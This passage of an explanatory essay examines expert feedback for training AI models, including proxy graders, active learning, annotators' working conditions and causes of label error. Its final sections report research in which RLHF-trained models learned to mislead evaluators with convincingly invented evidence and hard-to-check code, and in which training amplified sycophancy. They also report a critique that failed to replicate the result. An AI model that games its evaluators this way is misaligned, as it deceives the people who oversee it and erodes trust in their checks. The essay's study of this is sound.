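A rubric is a written list of grading criteria. The expert model wrote each one after reading ten answers along with its own grades and the proxy's, and Ye and Benton kept the rubrics that best reproduced the expert's judgement on other answers. Most of the expert samples were used for this selection and the checks for over-optimisation, not for writing the rubrics. The rubric helped with stories, but mainly in the first round. For research plans it did no better than the proxy without any feedback, so the thirtyfold saving there had no benefit. Putting a few of the expert's graded examples in a general grading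 prompt was largely ineffective.

With fine-tuning, the proxy learned to write the expert's whole critique and then the score. It needed a first batch of 3,000 to 20,000 graded answers, depending on the setting, because training on only a few made it agree with the expert less than before. After that, it received new critiques every few hundred steps. Cutting the illustrative $2.8 million budget threefold would leave about $925,000, and cutting it twentyfold would leave about $139,000, though in the story task the cheaper option gave up a fifth of the improvement.

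Ye and Benton also trained a proxy to predict the expert's score without using the critiques. Although they trained it on as much data as the largest fine-tuning set for stories, the policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps after every update. The policy took much longer to over-optimise against proxies trained on the critiques, probably because a low score can have many explanations. If the pharmacist gives an answer 40 out of 100, the problem could be the dose, the tone or the length, whereas in a critique the pharmacist can explain that the interval was too short for this patient.

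Experts may even be able to skip the score and only explain what is wrong with an answer, leaving the proxy to generate the score. In another experiment, the proxy received the expert's critique without the score and generated its own assessment. It was then trained to produce that assessment without seeing the critique. This recovered about 80% of the gap for stories, as much as training on the same amount of feedback with scores.

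Ye and Benton also tested whether a developer must keep going back to the experts. They took the proxies from successive rounds of the story task and trained a new policy from scratch on each. The proxies from the second and third rounds recovered the full gap, but the first-round proxy, which was based only on critiques of the original model's answers, did not. Collecting one large batch of feedback at the start is therefore a poor substitute for collecting smaller batches throughout training.

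### What a simulated expert leaves open

Ye and Benton measured the saving in expert samples, not hours. A detailed critique costs little more than a score when a language model writes it, but it takes a pharmacist considerably longer. If writing critiques doubled the time she spent on each answer, reviewing a tenth as many answers would cut the cost of her time to a fifth, not a tenth.

The simulated expert was also unusually easy to imitate because it followed one set of instructions and never got tired. Its scores for the same answer still varied, with a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points. In the research-plan task, the proxy and the expert were both Claude models, so they may judge plans in similar ways. This could help explain why the proxy did so well there without any feedback.

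The expert model whose critiques trained the proxy also evaluated the final result, so we can't tell from that evaluation whether human readers would prefer the stories. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice and acknowledge that human experts' preferences are more complex than the model's. Their results justify trying the loop with human experts, but a developer should test it with a few of them before budgeting for the tenfold saving.

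### Choosing which answers to show the expert

A developer could also need less expert feedback by choosing which answers the expert sees, an approach called active learning. Suppose the developer wants to find the level of kidney function, on a scale from 0 to 120, at which the right interval for the antibiotic changes. Asking the pharmacist about a patient at 60 rules out half the scale, and asking about the middle of the remaining half rules out half of that. Seven questions narrow the range to less than one unit. Patients picked at random mostly lie too far from the threshold to narrow the range, so it would take on the order of a hundred questions to do as well. MIT CSAIL's *Growing or Compressing Datasets* explains that in such simple cases, the error after $n$ questions falls like $2^{-n}$ with active learning and like $1/n$ with random choice.

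This example assumes the pharmacist never makes a mistake. If she misreads the first case, the search moves to the wrong half of the scale and stays there.

Comparisons between answers need a different rule. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, treats the choice of comparisons as a problem of experimental design, where each new label should improve the reward model as much as possible. The Bradley-Terry model gives an idea of which pairs to choose. Suppose an answer's score is a weight $w$ times some feature, and two answers differ by $z$ in that feature. The information that one comparison provides about $w$ is

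$$I = p(1-p)\,z^2, \qquad p = \sigma(wz),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the judge prefers the answer with more of the feature. With $w = 1$, two answers that do not differ provide no information. At a difference of 2.4 the information peaks at 0.44, and at 6 it is back down to 0.09, because almost everyone would make the same choice. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, likewise recommend pairs with moderate differences in reward, spread over many kinds of answer. But a developer has to estimate the differences with the very reward model that still needs training, and the survey cautions that researchers have not fully studied how good the necessary approximations are for deep networks.

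Ye and Benton found that selecting answers by either of two methods brought the proxy no closer to the expert than choosing them at random. One method picked the answers on which the proxy's repeated grades varied most, and the other picked those on which the proxy and the expert disagreed most. Two prompts made from the same answers differed more in quality than the selection methods did on average. However, they tested only the selection of a handful of examples for a prompt, from a pool of about 100. Selection might matter more when choosing thousands of answers for fine-tuning.

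In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) used larger sets of labels and still found no consistent advantage in selecting which answers to label over choosing random pairs. They applied DPO to models with up to 7 billion parameters, collecting new labels from other models as training went on. Their selection method picked the questions on which the policy was least certain, then the pairs of answers with the largest estimated difference in reward. Each round took about 20 times as long as with random pairs. They suggest that answers from the current policy are already varied and relevant enough for a random sample to work well. The extra computing time would matter little if it saved hours of a doctor's work, but here there was no saving to offset it. Selection did prevent some runs with the weakest model from collapsing.

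Other researchers report large gains. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, matched or beat their comparison methods with as little as a sixth of the labelled data. Two of their methods select pairs with large rather than moderate predicted differences in quality, because recent work suggests that such pairs are good for fine-tuning a policy. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), an algorithm that chose its own comparisons needed only 20,000 labels to match offline RLHF, which collects its labels in advance, with more than 200,000. Not all of this tenfold gain comes from choosing the comparisons, because other methods in the same experiments that did not rely on labels collected in advance also did much better than offline RLHF. The paper's thousandfold gain at a million labels is an extrapolation.

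Selection can also make results worse. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested a selection method on simulated control tasks, mainly with simulated, error-free labels, and on two of the tasks the method did much worse than random choice. The paper also reports tests with labels from crowd workers, but notes that these may mix several sets of preferences, which its algorithms may not capture.

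The most striking case with real experts is Google's work on classifying unsafe advertisements. joejoe1313 (2025) describes the method in a blog post, *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*. A language model first labelled a large pool of examples. The software then found similar examples with different labels, and experts judged only those. The process repeated after each round of fine-tuning. PulseAugur's *Google AI develops active learning to cut LLM training data by 10,000x*, a machine-written summary, reports that Google needed fewer than 500 examples instead of 100,000, and that the model's agreement with the experts improved by up to 65%.

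These figures do not isolate the effect of selection, because the small set also had better labels. KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, reports that Google says the experts must agree closely, with a kappa above 0.8, for the method to beat crowd workers' labels. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, $\kappa = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e)$, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. For a choice between two equally common labels, a kappa of 0.8 means agreeing 90% of the time, and the InstructGPT annotators' 73% agreement would correspond to a kappa of 0.46.

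Random choice is therefore a sensible default. A developer who tries active selection should also have the experts judge a random sample, for a fair comparison. The random sample can also be used to estimate how often the model is wrong in ordinary use, since a set of deliberately hard questions gives a poor estimate.

### An expert's mistake reaches every score

Using fewer judgements also gives each one more influence. In the cheapest fine-tuning setting for stories, a proxy updated on 1,500 new critiques then graded 64 stories a step for 500 steps. That is 32,000 stories, or about 21 per critique. If the hospital trained a proxy on critiques that repeat the pharmacist's mistaken twelve-hour rule, the proxy would give low scores to correct eight-hour answers. The check for over-optimisation would not reveal the problem, because it also relies on her scores.

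Without a proxy, the developer would need 100,000 judgements, too many for the same pharmacist to make in a reasonable time. The developer would have to split the work among a dozen or more pharmacists, and some of them would probably disagree with her. With a proxy, the developer needs only 10,000 judgements, which take 2,500 hours, so she could make them all in little more than a year without anyone else checking her mistake. Having a second pharmacist judge the same answers independently would restore some of that disagreement. On the illustrative budget, this would raise the bill from about $280,000 to $555,000, still a fifth of the original cost.

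## Fair treatment of the people who give feedback

Recruiters such as Mercor hire experts as independent contractors, so a developer can buy feedback only when it needs it. The experts bear much of the burden of this flexibility because their work can stop when the developer no longer needs it. Other people contribute to training without any contract, including a user whose conversation the developer reuses or a patient whose kidney results appear in a pharmacist's correction.

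### Pay and security of work

Earlier complaints about AI training work concerned low-paid labelling abroad. Gazetteer SF's *Scale AI gets hit with another labor lawsuit* reports that contractors in Kenya and the Philippines did low-wage work for Scale AI, a large supplier of training data. As the industry grew, workers in California and elsewhere in the United States began to make similar complaints, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Surge AI is latest San Francisco startup accused of misclassifying its workers* (2025).

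Experts usually earn far more per hour than labellers, but they can't count on steady work. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news report, follows Katya (a pseudonym), a content marketer who lost her work to ChatGPT and then joined a Mercor project with several hundred others. They wrote questions for a chatbot, ideal answers and detailed lists of what made those answers good. The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor said a few days later that it was over. She had been saving for the advance rent on a flat. Mercor's next offer came on a Sunday evening and gave her 45 minutes between signing the contract and joining the first call.

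Bianet, a Turkish news site, interviewed a communications expert it calls Victoria, whose client cut the time allowed for each task. She was not paid for tasks that ran over. The project's workforce tripled, and her work fell from 20 hours a week to 3 hours in her last two weeks combined. She spent unpaid hours refreshing the page in case a task appeared. Another expert, Deniz, worked for the Russian company Yandex, which pays less than Mercor but has a reputation for stability. After two years, the 30 members of his team learned from an email that their project had ended.

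Unpaid time lowers the real hourly rate. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* quotes an estimate of 7.8 unpaid hours on a platform for every 14.8 paid ones. At that ratio, Mercor's advertised average of $111 an hour would fall to about $73, though the estimate may not hold for expert work. A platform that paid for those hours at the same rate would spend about 50% more on wages. Dagens PS also describes Reddit posts about unpaid tests that lead to no work, and a worker who claims to have lost $3,000 in earnings when a company closed their account over alleged cheating. Anonymous posts are weak evidence of how common this treatment is.

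Many Mercor contractors appear to work few hours, judging by the company's own figures. It pays more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article. About 30,000 people work through it each week, so the average is about $930 per person a week, or eight hours' pay at the advertised rate.

Eight hours may be exactly what some of them want. Arshom Foroutan, a doctor, told Fast Company that Mercor pays him as much per hour as medicine does, and that he would double his income if he did the work full-time. Alice Chiao, the emergency doctor whom Gold interviewed, values the chance to make chatbots' medical information safe and accurate. Katya liked the work too, and said it felt like having a real job. But Foroutan can fall back on a doctor's pay, whereas Katya needed the project to pay her rent, so notice before a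 project ends would matter more to her than a higher hourly rate.

### Disturbing material

Someone has to look at violent or abusive text if a model is to learn how to respond to it, as Scale AI argues in its defence against a January 2025 lawsuit. Inc.'s *Scale AI Sued For Subjecting Contract Workers to ‘Depraved’ Content* describes the suit, in which more than 100 contractors say they reviewed material about suicide, bestiality and violence against children. They say that nobody warned them, that they never received the counselling the company promised, and that some of them developed post-traumatic stress disorder. Scale AI disputes the suit and says it doesn't accept projects that may include child sexual abuse material.

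Even if the work is necessary, a developer can warn people beforehand, provide counselling and let them decline a task. But the right to decline does little to help someone in Victoria's position, who might wait hours for another task.

Methods that need fewer labels could expose fewer people to disturbing material, but they could also make each person's work harder. Google's method for classifying unsafe advertisements, for example, sent experts only examples that were difficult to classify. With a similar method, a reviewer of violent material would see fewer items, but without the harmless ones in between.

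### Surveillance and secrecy

Companies that hire people to work from home have reasons to check on them, since a contractor might let a chatbot write the critique or have someone less qualified do the work. People disagree about how much monitoring this justifies.

On 27 October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in four EU countries against Scale AI over Outlier, its platform for freelancers. According to Reuters' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*, the complaints describe up to 19 trackers that record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Researchers at DiPLab, a Paris collective, found that someone could turn the resulting file into a video of the whole work session. Workers also had to submit identity documents and face videos repeatedly. Four of them asked Outlier for copies of their data, and noyb says none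 received an answer.

In Reuters' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*, Scale AI calls the claims unfounded and says that it discloses its practices, that workers consent to them and that it uses standard tools to prevent fraud. Some projects also record workers' screens, but workers must switch the recording on themselves. According to the terms described in Volný's *Trénují umělou inteligenci, ale někdo sleduje i je* (2026), a Czech report, Outlier captures the screen about once a minute and warns that the images may include private messages and information about other people.

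Consent is a weak justification for monitoring workers when refusing means losing the work. One worker, Katya, had to install monitoring software before she could start, and she agreed at once because she was short of money. A less intrusive way to check experts' work would be to have a second expert judge a sample of the same answers.

The data that companies collect about workers can harm them if it leaks. After a data breach at Mercor, contractors filed at least seven class actions, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). The contractors allege that the breach exposed recordings of job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of their computers. Mercor strongly disputes the claims and says it acted quickly to remedy the breach.

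Contractors may know very little about the developer. Katya's managers referred only to "the client" and never explained what the project was for. Developers have a commercial reason for this secrecy, because their training methods are valuable to competitors. But a pharmacist who doesn't know who will use her judgements, or for what, can't refuse work whose purpose she objects to. A recruiter could at least disclose the kind of product and its intended use without naming the client.

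### Credit and ownership of expertise

A developer pays an hourly expert once for a judgement that it can use many times, as Ye and Benton did with their simulated expert's critiques. A royalty would give the expert a share of the value of that reuse, but also of the risk that her feedback turned out to be useless. Royalties would be hard to calculate for a fine-tuned model, because training mixes the effects of many examples. A stored correction is easier to credit, because the hospital can keep the pharmacist's name with the record and count how often the assistant retrieves it.

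Some of what an expert knows may belong to someone else. If the pharmacist copied her hospital's dosing protocol into a rubric, she would be selling her employer's work along with her own judgement. The plaintiffs suing Mercor claim it trained clients' models on material that other companies may own. They also claim it used recorded job interviews to train AI models. If so, even unsuccessful applicants supplied expertise without pay.

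### The argument that experts train their replacements

The New York Times article in The Star describes Mercor's contractors as helping to make their own jobs and their colleagues' jobs obsolete. As an objection to the work, this depends on four premises:

1. Expert feedback makes models better at the experts' work.
2. Employers will use the better models to employ fewer experts.
3. Without the feedback, this would happen later or not at all.
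4. The pay does not make up for the loss.

There is good evidence, including the InstructGPT results, that feedback improves a model's answers. But answering questions is only part of most jobs, as Chiao's remark about sitting with patients suggests.

The evidence on employment is weaker. Dagens PS cites projections from a Tufts University index that 9.3 million American jobs could disappear within two to five years and that 57% of writers' jobs are at risk. Katya did lose her work to ChatGPT, but her case doesn't show whether feedback from other writers contributed.

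A pharmacist has little to gain by refusing to give feedback alone, because Mercor can ask another. If most pharmacists refused, developers would lose much of an already scarce supply of expert feedback, so the profession could benefit from acting together. This is a reason for unions or professional bodies to negotiate terms.

Good pay may be enough for the expert who accepts the work, but it does nothing for colleagues who lose their jobs without being asked. Their position seems to me the hardest part of the argument to answer.

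Chiao rejects the whole description. She expects AI to help with scans, charts and notes, giving doctors more time with patients. Foody, Mercor's chief executive, predicts that within ten years most jobs will consist largely of training AI agents, though his company would profit if he were right. Chiao's reply is most convincing where experts have a say in how their employer uses the tool. The hospital's pharmacist can see whether her corrections shorten the queue or lead the hospital to cut her hours, but a contractor who doesn't know the client can't tell whether she will ever use the tool she is improving.

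### Whether using a product is consent to teach it

Katya's second assignment was to grade conversations between a chatbot and real users, many of whom seemed to be practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam. Whether these users expected a stranger to read and grade their conversations depends on what the developer had told them and whether they understood it.

A user consents to training only if they know about it and can refuse without losing the product. Using the product shows only that they want what it does. Under an opt-in rule, the developer uses a conversation only if the user has agreed. An opt-out rule lets the developer use it unless the user has objected, so people who never found the setting count as willing.

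The best argument for using conversations unless users opt out is that every user benefits from improvements based on other people's conversations. A model that learns only from people who opt in may also learn from an unrepresentative group. But a developer can deal with much of this by asking every user a plain yes-or-no question before the first conversation, with neither answer selected in advance, so that silence doesn't count as agreement.

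Clicking thumbs-down is closer to consent, because the user means to tell the developer something. But a user who clicks it to report a wrong drug dose may not expect the developer to keep the whole conversation, including what she wrote earlier about her illness.

Users who agree to let a developer train on their conversations will find it hard to withdraw that consent later, because the developer can delete a conversation from its dataset but not from a model that has already trained on it. They should know this before they agree.

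### Patients and other third parties

Developers can ask users for consent. But a patient described in a pharmacist's correction may never have used the assistant, and consent from the pharmacist or the hospital is not the patient's consent.

Even without a name, a rare illness, an age and a date of admission can identify a patient in a small town. Yet the record has to include the kidney function that explains the correction. The hospital can reduce this conflict by keeping the facts that determine the dose and removing or changing the rest. It can also keep the feedback on its own network, as the Shanghai hospital did when it ran its model.

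Chiao uses real scenarios from her decades of practice when she trains models. This need not reveal anything about a particular patient, but the expert must decide which details are safe to include. Screen recording adds another risk, because if a pharmacist had a patient's record open while working on a recorded project, the software could capture it even if she left it out of her feedback.

### What the law requires

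Many legal protections depend on whether a worker is an employee, and contractors in the United States have gone to court over how they are classified. The plaintiff in the Surge AI suit alleges that the company deliberately misclassified him and other annotators, made them do unpaid training and set near-impossible time limits. Mercor faced three class actions over its use of contractors in the seven months before its data breach, according to Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI*. *AI Training Platform Misclassifies College Workers, Suit Says* (Morse, 2026) reports another proposed class action, from July 2026, over the classification of thousands of college students and other workers.

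Bianet reports that Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included misclassification, unpaid waiting time and psychological harm. A settlement compensates workers without deciding whether they were employees. The US Department of Labor had dropped its own investigation of the company in May 2025.

The European Union's Platform Work Directive makes it easier to establish that someone is an employee. If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls the work, the law presumes employment and the platform has to prove otherwise. The directive covers online work performed in the EU, wherever the platform is based, so it could apply to an American company's annotators in Italy but would not help annotators in Kenya.

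The EU Platform Work Directive's limits on monitoring also protect genuinely self-employed people, from the start of recruitment. Article 7 forbids platforms to use automated monitoring to process personal data about private conversations, or to collect workers' data while they are not working or offering to work. Outlier's screen recordings could conflict with this if they capture private messages, and the article contains no exception for workers who consent. The article also bans identifying workers by comparing their biometric data with a database of other people's, but checking a worker's face against her own passport may remain lawful.

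Platforms must also explain in writing why they suspend accounts or refuse payment. Workers gain access to human review of significant decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*. This would matter to someone who lost $3,000 over a disputed accusation of cheating.

Governments had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to 444.hu's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). Eight governments had not published a draft by late November, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026). The European Commission can take countries that missed the deadline to court, and the court can fine them.

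The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency that sets labour standards, adopted the first global treaty on platform work on 12 June 2026. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) reports a vote of 406 to 8, with the United States against and the United Kingdom abstaining. The treaty, Convention 193, explicitly covers online data labelling. It would give platform workers the right to a safe working environment and to collective bargaining whatever their employment status, but would guarantee a minimum wage only to employees. Unlike the EU directive, the convention contains no presumption of employment, as Mondaq's *ILO Adopts Global Standard On Platform Work* (2026) points out. It needs two ratifications to take effect, according to Benin Web TV's *Digital economy* (2026), and would bind only the countries that ratify it, so labellers in Kenya would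 benefit only if Kenya ratified it.

Neither instrument is aimed at users, patients, or a pharmacist who corrects an assistant as part of her hospital job. The pharmacist has to rely on ordinary employment law, and users and patients on privacy law.

### How poor conditions can damage the data

Developers also have a practical reason to treat contributors well. Thomas Le Bonniec, who studied Outlier for DiPLab, told Reuters that it offered bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. That allows about seven minutes per task for someone who works all 24 hours, and under five for someone who sleeps for eight of them. Five minutes may be enough for a simple comparison, but it is too short for a pharmacist to check a long answer against a patient's medication list, and the bonus rewards her for finishing whether or not she has checked.

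Unclear instructions can do similar damage. On Victoria's project, the grading criteria kept changing and team leaders rarely answered questions. Two experts who agree about an answer could grade it differently because they were following different versions of the rules, and a reward model would be trained on both grades. When a project ends suddenly, the developer also loses people who know how to apply its criteria, and has to train replacements if the project restarts.

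These accounts show how bad labels could arise, but they don't include data on how accurate the labels were. A developer could test this by having two groups of pharmacists label the same answers, one with the usual time limit and one without, and comparing both sets of labels with a senior panel's verdicts. The developer could then weigh the extra time against the mistakes it prevents.

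## The ways in which feedback can be wrong

Researchers often group hurried mistakes, false beliefs and differing goals together as noise. More time would help a pharmacist who misreads laboratory results because she is in a hurry, but not one who learned the wrong dosing rule, and two pharmacists who want different things for a patient would still disagree. A developer who wants fewer bad labels therefore needs to know what causes them. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, criticise earlier work for assuming that labels flip at random at one fixed rate, whatever the answer is about.

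### Six causes and a test for each

| Cause | The pharmacist's case | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Random slip | She means to reject the eight-hour interval but clicks "approve". | Show her the same case a few weeks later. She will probably give a different answer. |
| Systematic error | She learned the wrong threshold for kidney function, so she asks for longer intervals than patients need. | Give her cases with known answers. Most of her mistakes lean towards too little of the drug. |
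| Ignorance of the subject | She works with adults and has to judge a dose for a premature baby. | Compare her results on known cases inside and outside her field. Outside it, she does little better than guessing. |
| Not seeing the outcome | The dose looks safe, and nobody shows her the next day's blood test. | Show her the blood test and ask again. She changes her verdict. |
| Strategic or malicious feedback | She approves everything to earn a bonus for speed, or someone who sells a rival drug alters her labels. | Remove the bonus, and compare the stored labels with her original ones. The verdicts change although the facts have not. |
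| Legitimate disagreement | She prefers the interval that the patient will manage to keep to. A colleague prefers the one most likely to cure the infection. | Give both of them all the facts and time to talk. They still disagree, and each can explain why. |

A wrong label can have several causes. For example, if every pharmacist who knows nothing about premature babies falls back on the adult dose, their ignorance produces a systematic error. Feedback that passes a test for one kind of error may still contain another, since a pharmacist who answers consistently may be repeating the same mistake.

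Even accidental mistakes in feedback are not completely random. Xu and colleagues expect more of them on long answers, which take more effort to judge. They also cite earlier work in which a 10% rise in flipped labels could cut a trained model's win rate in comparisons by 30%.

The standard pipeline cannot distinguish legitimate disagreement from error. Suppose 60% of pharmacists prefer dosing every eight hours because it is more likely to cure the patient, and 40% prefer every twelve because the patient would skip a night-time dose. The Bradley-Terry model fits a score gap of 0.41, because $\sigma(0.41)$ is about 0.60. It would fit the same gap if all the pharmacists preferred eight hours and 40% of them had clicked the wrong button. A policy trained hard enough on those scores will recommend eight hours to everyone, including patients who would skip the night-time dose.

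### Independent and shared errors

The usual remedy for unreliable judges is to ask more of them. Suppose the hospital consults three pharmacists who are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right whenever all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896.$$

If all three pharmacists learned from the same faulty dosing chart and make the same mistakes, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as one pharmacist alone. Real groups probably fall between this case and fully independent errors. If half of each pharmacist's errors are shared by all, the majority of three is right about 87% of the time, and adding more pharmacists will never raise that above 90%.

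Agreement between annotators is a poor measure of their accuracy, because people who make the same mistake agree with each other. InstructGPT's annotators, for example, agreed on about 73% of comparisons. If each comparison had a right answer, one of the two annotators was wrong in every disagreement, so annotators were wrong at least 13.5% of the time on average. If their errors were independent, each of them would have been right about 84% of the time, but if they shared mistakes, their accuracy could have been much lower.

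Computer programs allow a better check, because tests can establish whether a program works. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had students judge whether programs were correct. Two students' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with each other, but a student's verdict had a correlation of only 0.49 with the truth. The correlation between two students would be about $0.49 \times 0.49$, or 0.24, if the truth were the only thing their verdicts had in common, so they must have shared many of their errors.

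The way the students tested programs may explain this. In a pilot study, they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers, so they would have missed the same bugs. An automatic score based on only the two easiest tests for each problem had a correlation of 0.59 with the students' verdicts, and predicted them better than the program's actual correctness did.

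### Disputed answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Experts' errors are harder to measure, because finding them takes someone who knows better than the expert. The best-documented dispute over expert answers concerns Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions for testing language models. Its reference answers are expert judgements that developers treat as correct, though they are not feedback on a deployed model.

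*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) describes the solution to each of its questions as unambiguous and easy to verify. Subject experts wrote the questions, several graduate-level reviewers commented on them, and then the organisers and expert reviewers approved them. The organisers also invited the public to report problems after the release.

FutureHouse, a research organisation, used its own AI literature-search agent and independent experts to check the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that the exam's reviewers had spent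 only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of how models reason about physics, closely examined 99 questions from a larger set of physicists' questions and found that 16 had an incorrect or physically impossible reference answer. The researchers chose questions that required several steps of reasoning, so the 16% may not hold for the rest.

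These error rates are approximate, because published research can be wrong and an AI agent can misread it. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a later revision of the benchmark, still leaves some questions in dispute. But even the physics figure is far too high to justify accepting an expert's answer without checking it.

The organisers probably raised the error rate by rejecting any question that the leading models could answer. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong reference answer, and the models correctly answer 80% of the other 950. The rule removes those 760 questions but almost none of the 50, because a model that gives the right answer disagrees with the reference and is marked wrong. That leaves about 240 questions, of which about 21% have wrong reference answers, compared with 5% of the original submissions.

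If a hospital trained its assistant only on cases where the pharmacist overruled it, the pharmacist's own mistakes would make up a larger share of the training data as the assistant improved. This is because the assistant would make fewer mistakes for the pharmacist to correct.

### Whether experts are simply less noisy

It is reasonable to expect experts to make fewer slips than other annotators, and fewer errors from ignorance within their own field. But their remaining errors may be harder to remove, because people with the same training tend to have learned the same mistakes.

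Suppose annotators are right 80% of the time and make independent errors, while experts are right 90% of the time but all make the same errors. A majority of five annotators would be right 94% of the time, while a majority of any number of experts would still be right only 90% of the time. The annotators' advantage depends on their being right 80% of the time individually. They might be that accurate when judging whether an explanation is clear, but they could only guess about the antibiotic, and taking a majority vote would not make their guesses more reliable.

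An expert may also be more confident in a wrong answer than an annotator who knows their own limits. The hospital can test for this by asking the pharmacist to state how likely each of her verdicts is to be right. If she is well calibrated, about 90% of the verdicts to which she gives a 90% probability will be right. Overconfidence would be especially harmful in a system like Tablan and colleagues' agent memory, which does not allow the agent to weaken a rule that comes from a correction.

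Experts who know all the relevant facts can still disagree because they have different values. One infection specialist may choose the drug most likely to cure the current patient, while another saves it for later patients to slow the spread of resistance. Some of the answers in Humanity's Last Exam that depend on interpretation may involve this kind of disagreement, and counting those answers as expert errors would overstate how often experts are wrong.

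Expertise does not carry over from one speciality to another. A pharmacist who treats adults may not notice that a question about a premature baby is beyond her expertise, because she uses the drug every day. A single reliability figure for all her feedback would not show that it is less reliable on such questions.

### Errors that training itself produces

The pharmacist's errors described so far do not depend on the model. But a model trained on her approval will gradually produce more of whatever she approves, including answers she approves by mistake. "A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" (Kaufmann et al.) notes the concern that a model may learn to exploit errors in human judgement.

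Suppose a reviewer at a hospital accepts 5% of an AI assistant's obviously wrong answers and 85% of its persuasive wrong ones. Before training, 80% of the assistant's wrong answers are obvious, so she accepts $0.8 \times 5\% + 0.2 \times 85\%$, or 21% of all wrong answers. Training on her feedback removes the obvious mistakes faster, because she rejects them more often. If only 20% of the remaining wrong answers are obvious, she will accept 69% of them all. Her judgement has not changed, but the hospital can no longer rely on the error rate it measured for her before training.

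A small bias in people's preferences can have a similar effect. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises research by Sharma and colleagues, who found that evaluators were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Training on these preferences sometimes made models agree with users at the expense of truth. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses when such a bias passes from the preference data into the reward and then into the model's behaviour.

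Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to detect. In a reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it. Each group evaluated the model's answers to 250 questions, from before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had written them.

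For the reading task, the researchers trained one model using a reward model that imitated people's judgements of similar arguments. They trained a second model using rewards based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. For the programming task, they rewarded the model for programs that passed the two easiest tests.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
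|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models' answers were barely more accurate. In the first row, evaluators ended up doing worse than random guessing. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so harder questions do not explain the increase in that column.

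Lack of effort does not explain the evaluators' mistakes. They earned more for correct verdicts, and they spent at least as long on the trained model's answers as on the untrained model's. After RLHF, the reading model invented or selected evidence more convincingly and stopped contradicting itself. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. Models trained on actual correctness misled people far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

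People can normally spot over-optimisation by reading the answers, but here the answers also persuaded their readers, so a developer who reads a few samples could be misled too.

### The failed replication

The experiment's critics doubt that it shows training on human feedback rewarding models for misleading people under ordinary conditions, though they do not dispute that this can happen. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the study's code and found that the question-answering model saw only the beginning of each passage during training. They estimate that this left out the information needed to choose the right answer in about 86–88% of cases. The reward model saw none of the passage. The question-answering model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly and could raise its score only by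 making its answers more convincing.

A repeat of the training in the setting with general preferences used full passages, a newer model and written reasoning before each answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original it had stayed near 50%. When the passages were cut short again but the newer model and written reasoning were kept, accuracy barely rose above chance, though it no longer fell as the proxy reward climbed. The original result therefore depended on the training setup, and the missing text was only one of the reasons for it.

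Chandna and colleagues found that about a third of the programming problems were cut short and that the length limit on answers may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model.

Wen and colleagues defend their design in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a forum version of the critique. They argue that training software commonly cuts long texts, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long source. But their original paper presented the setup as standard practice and did not mention either limitation.

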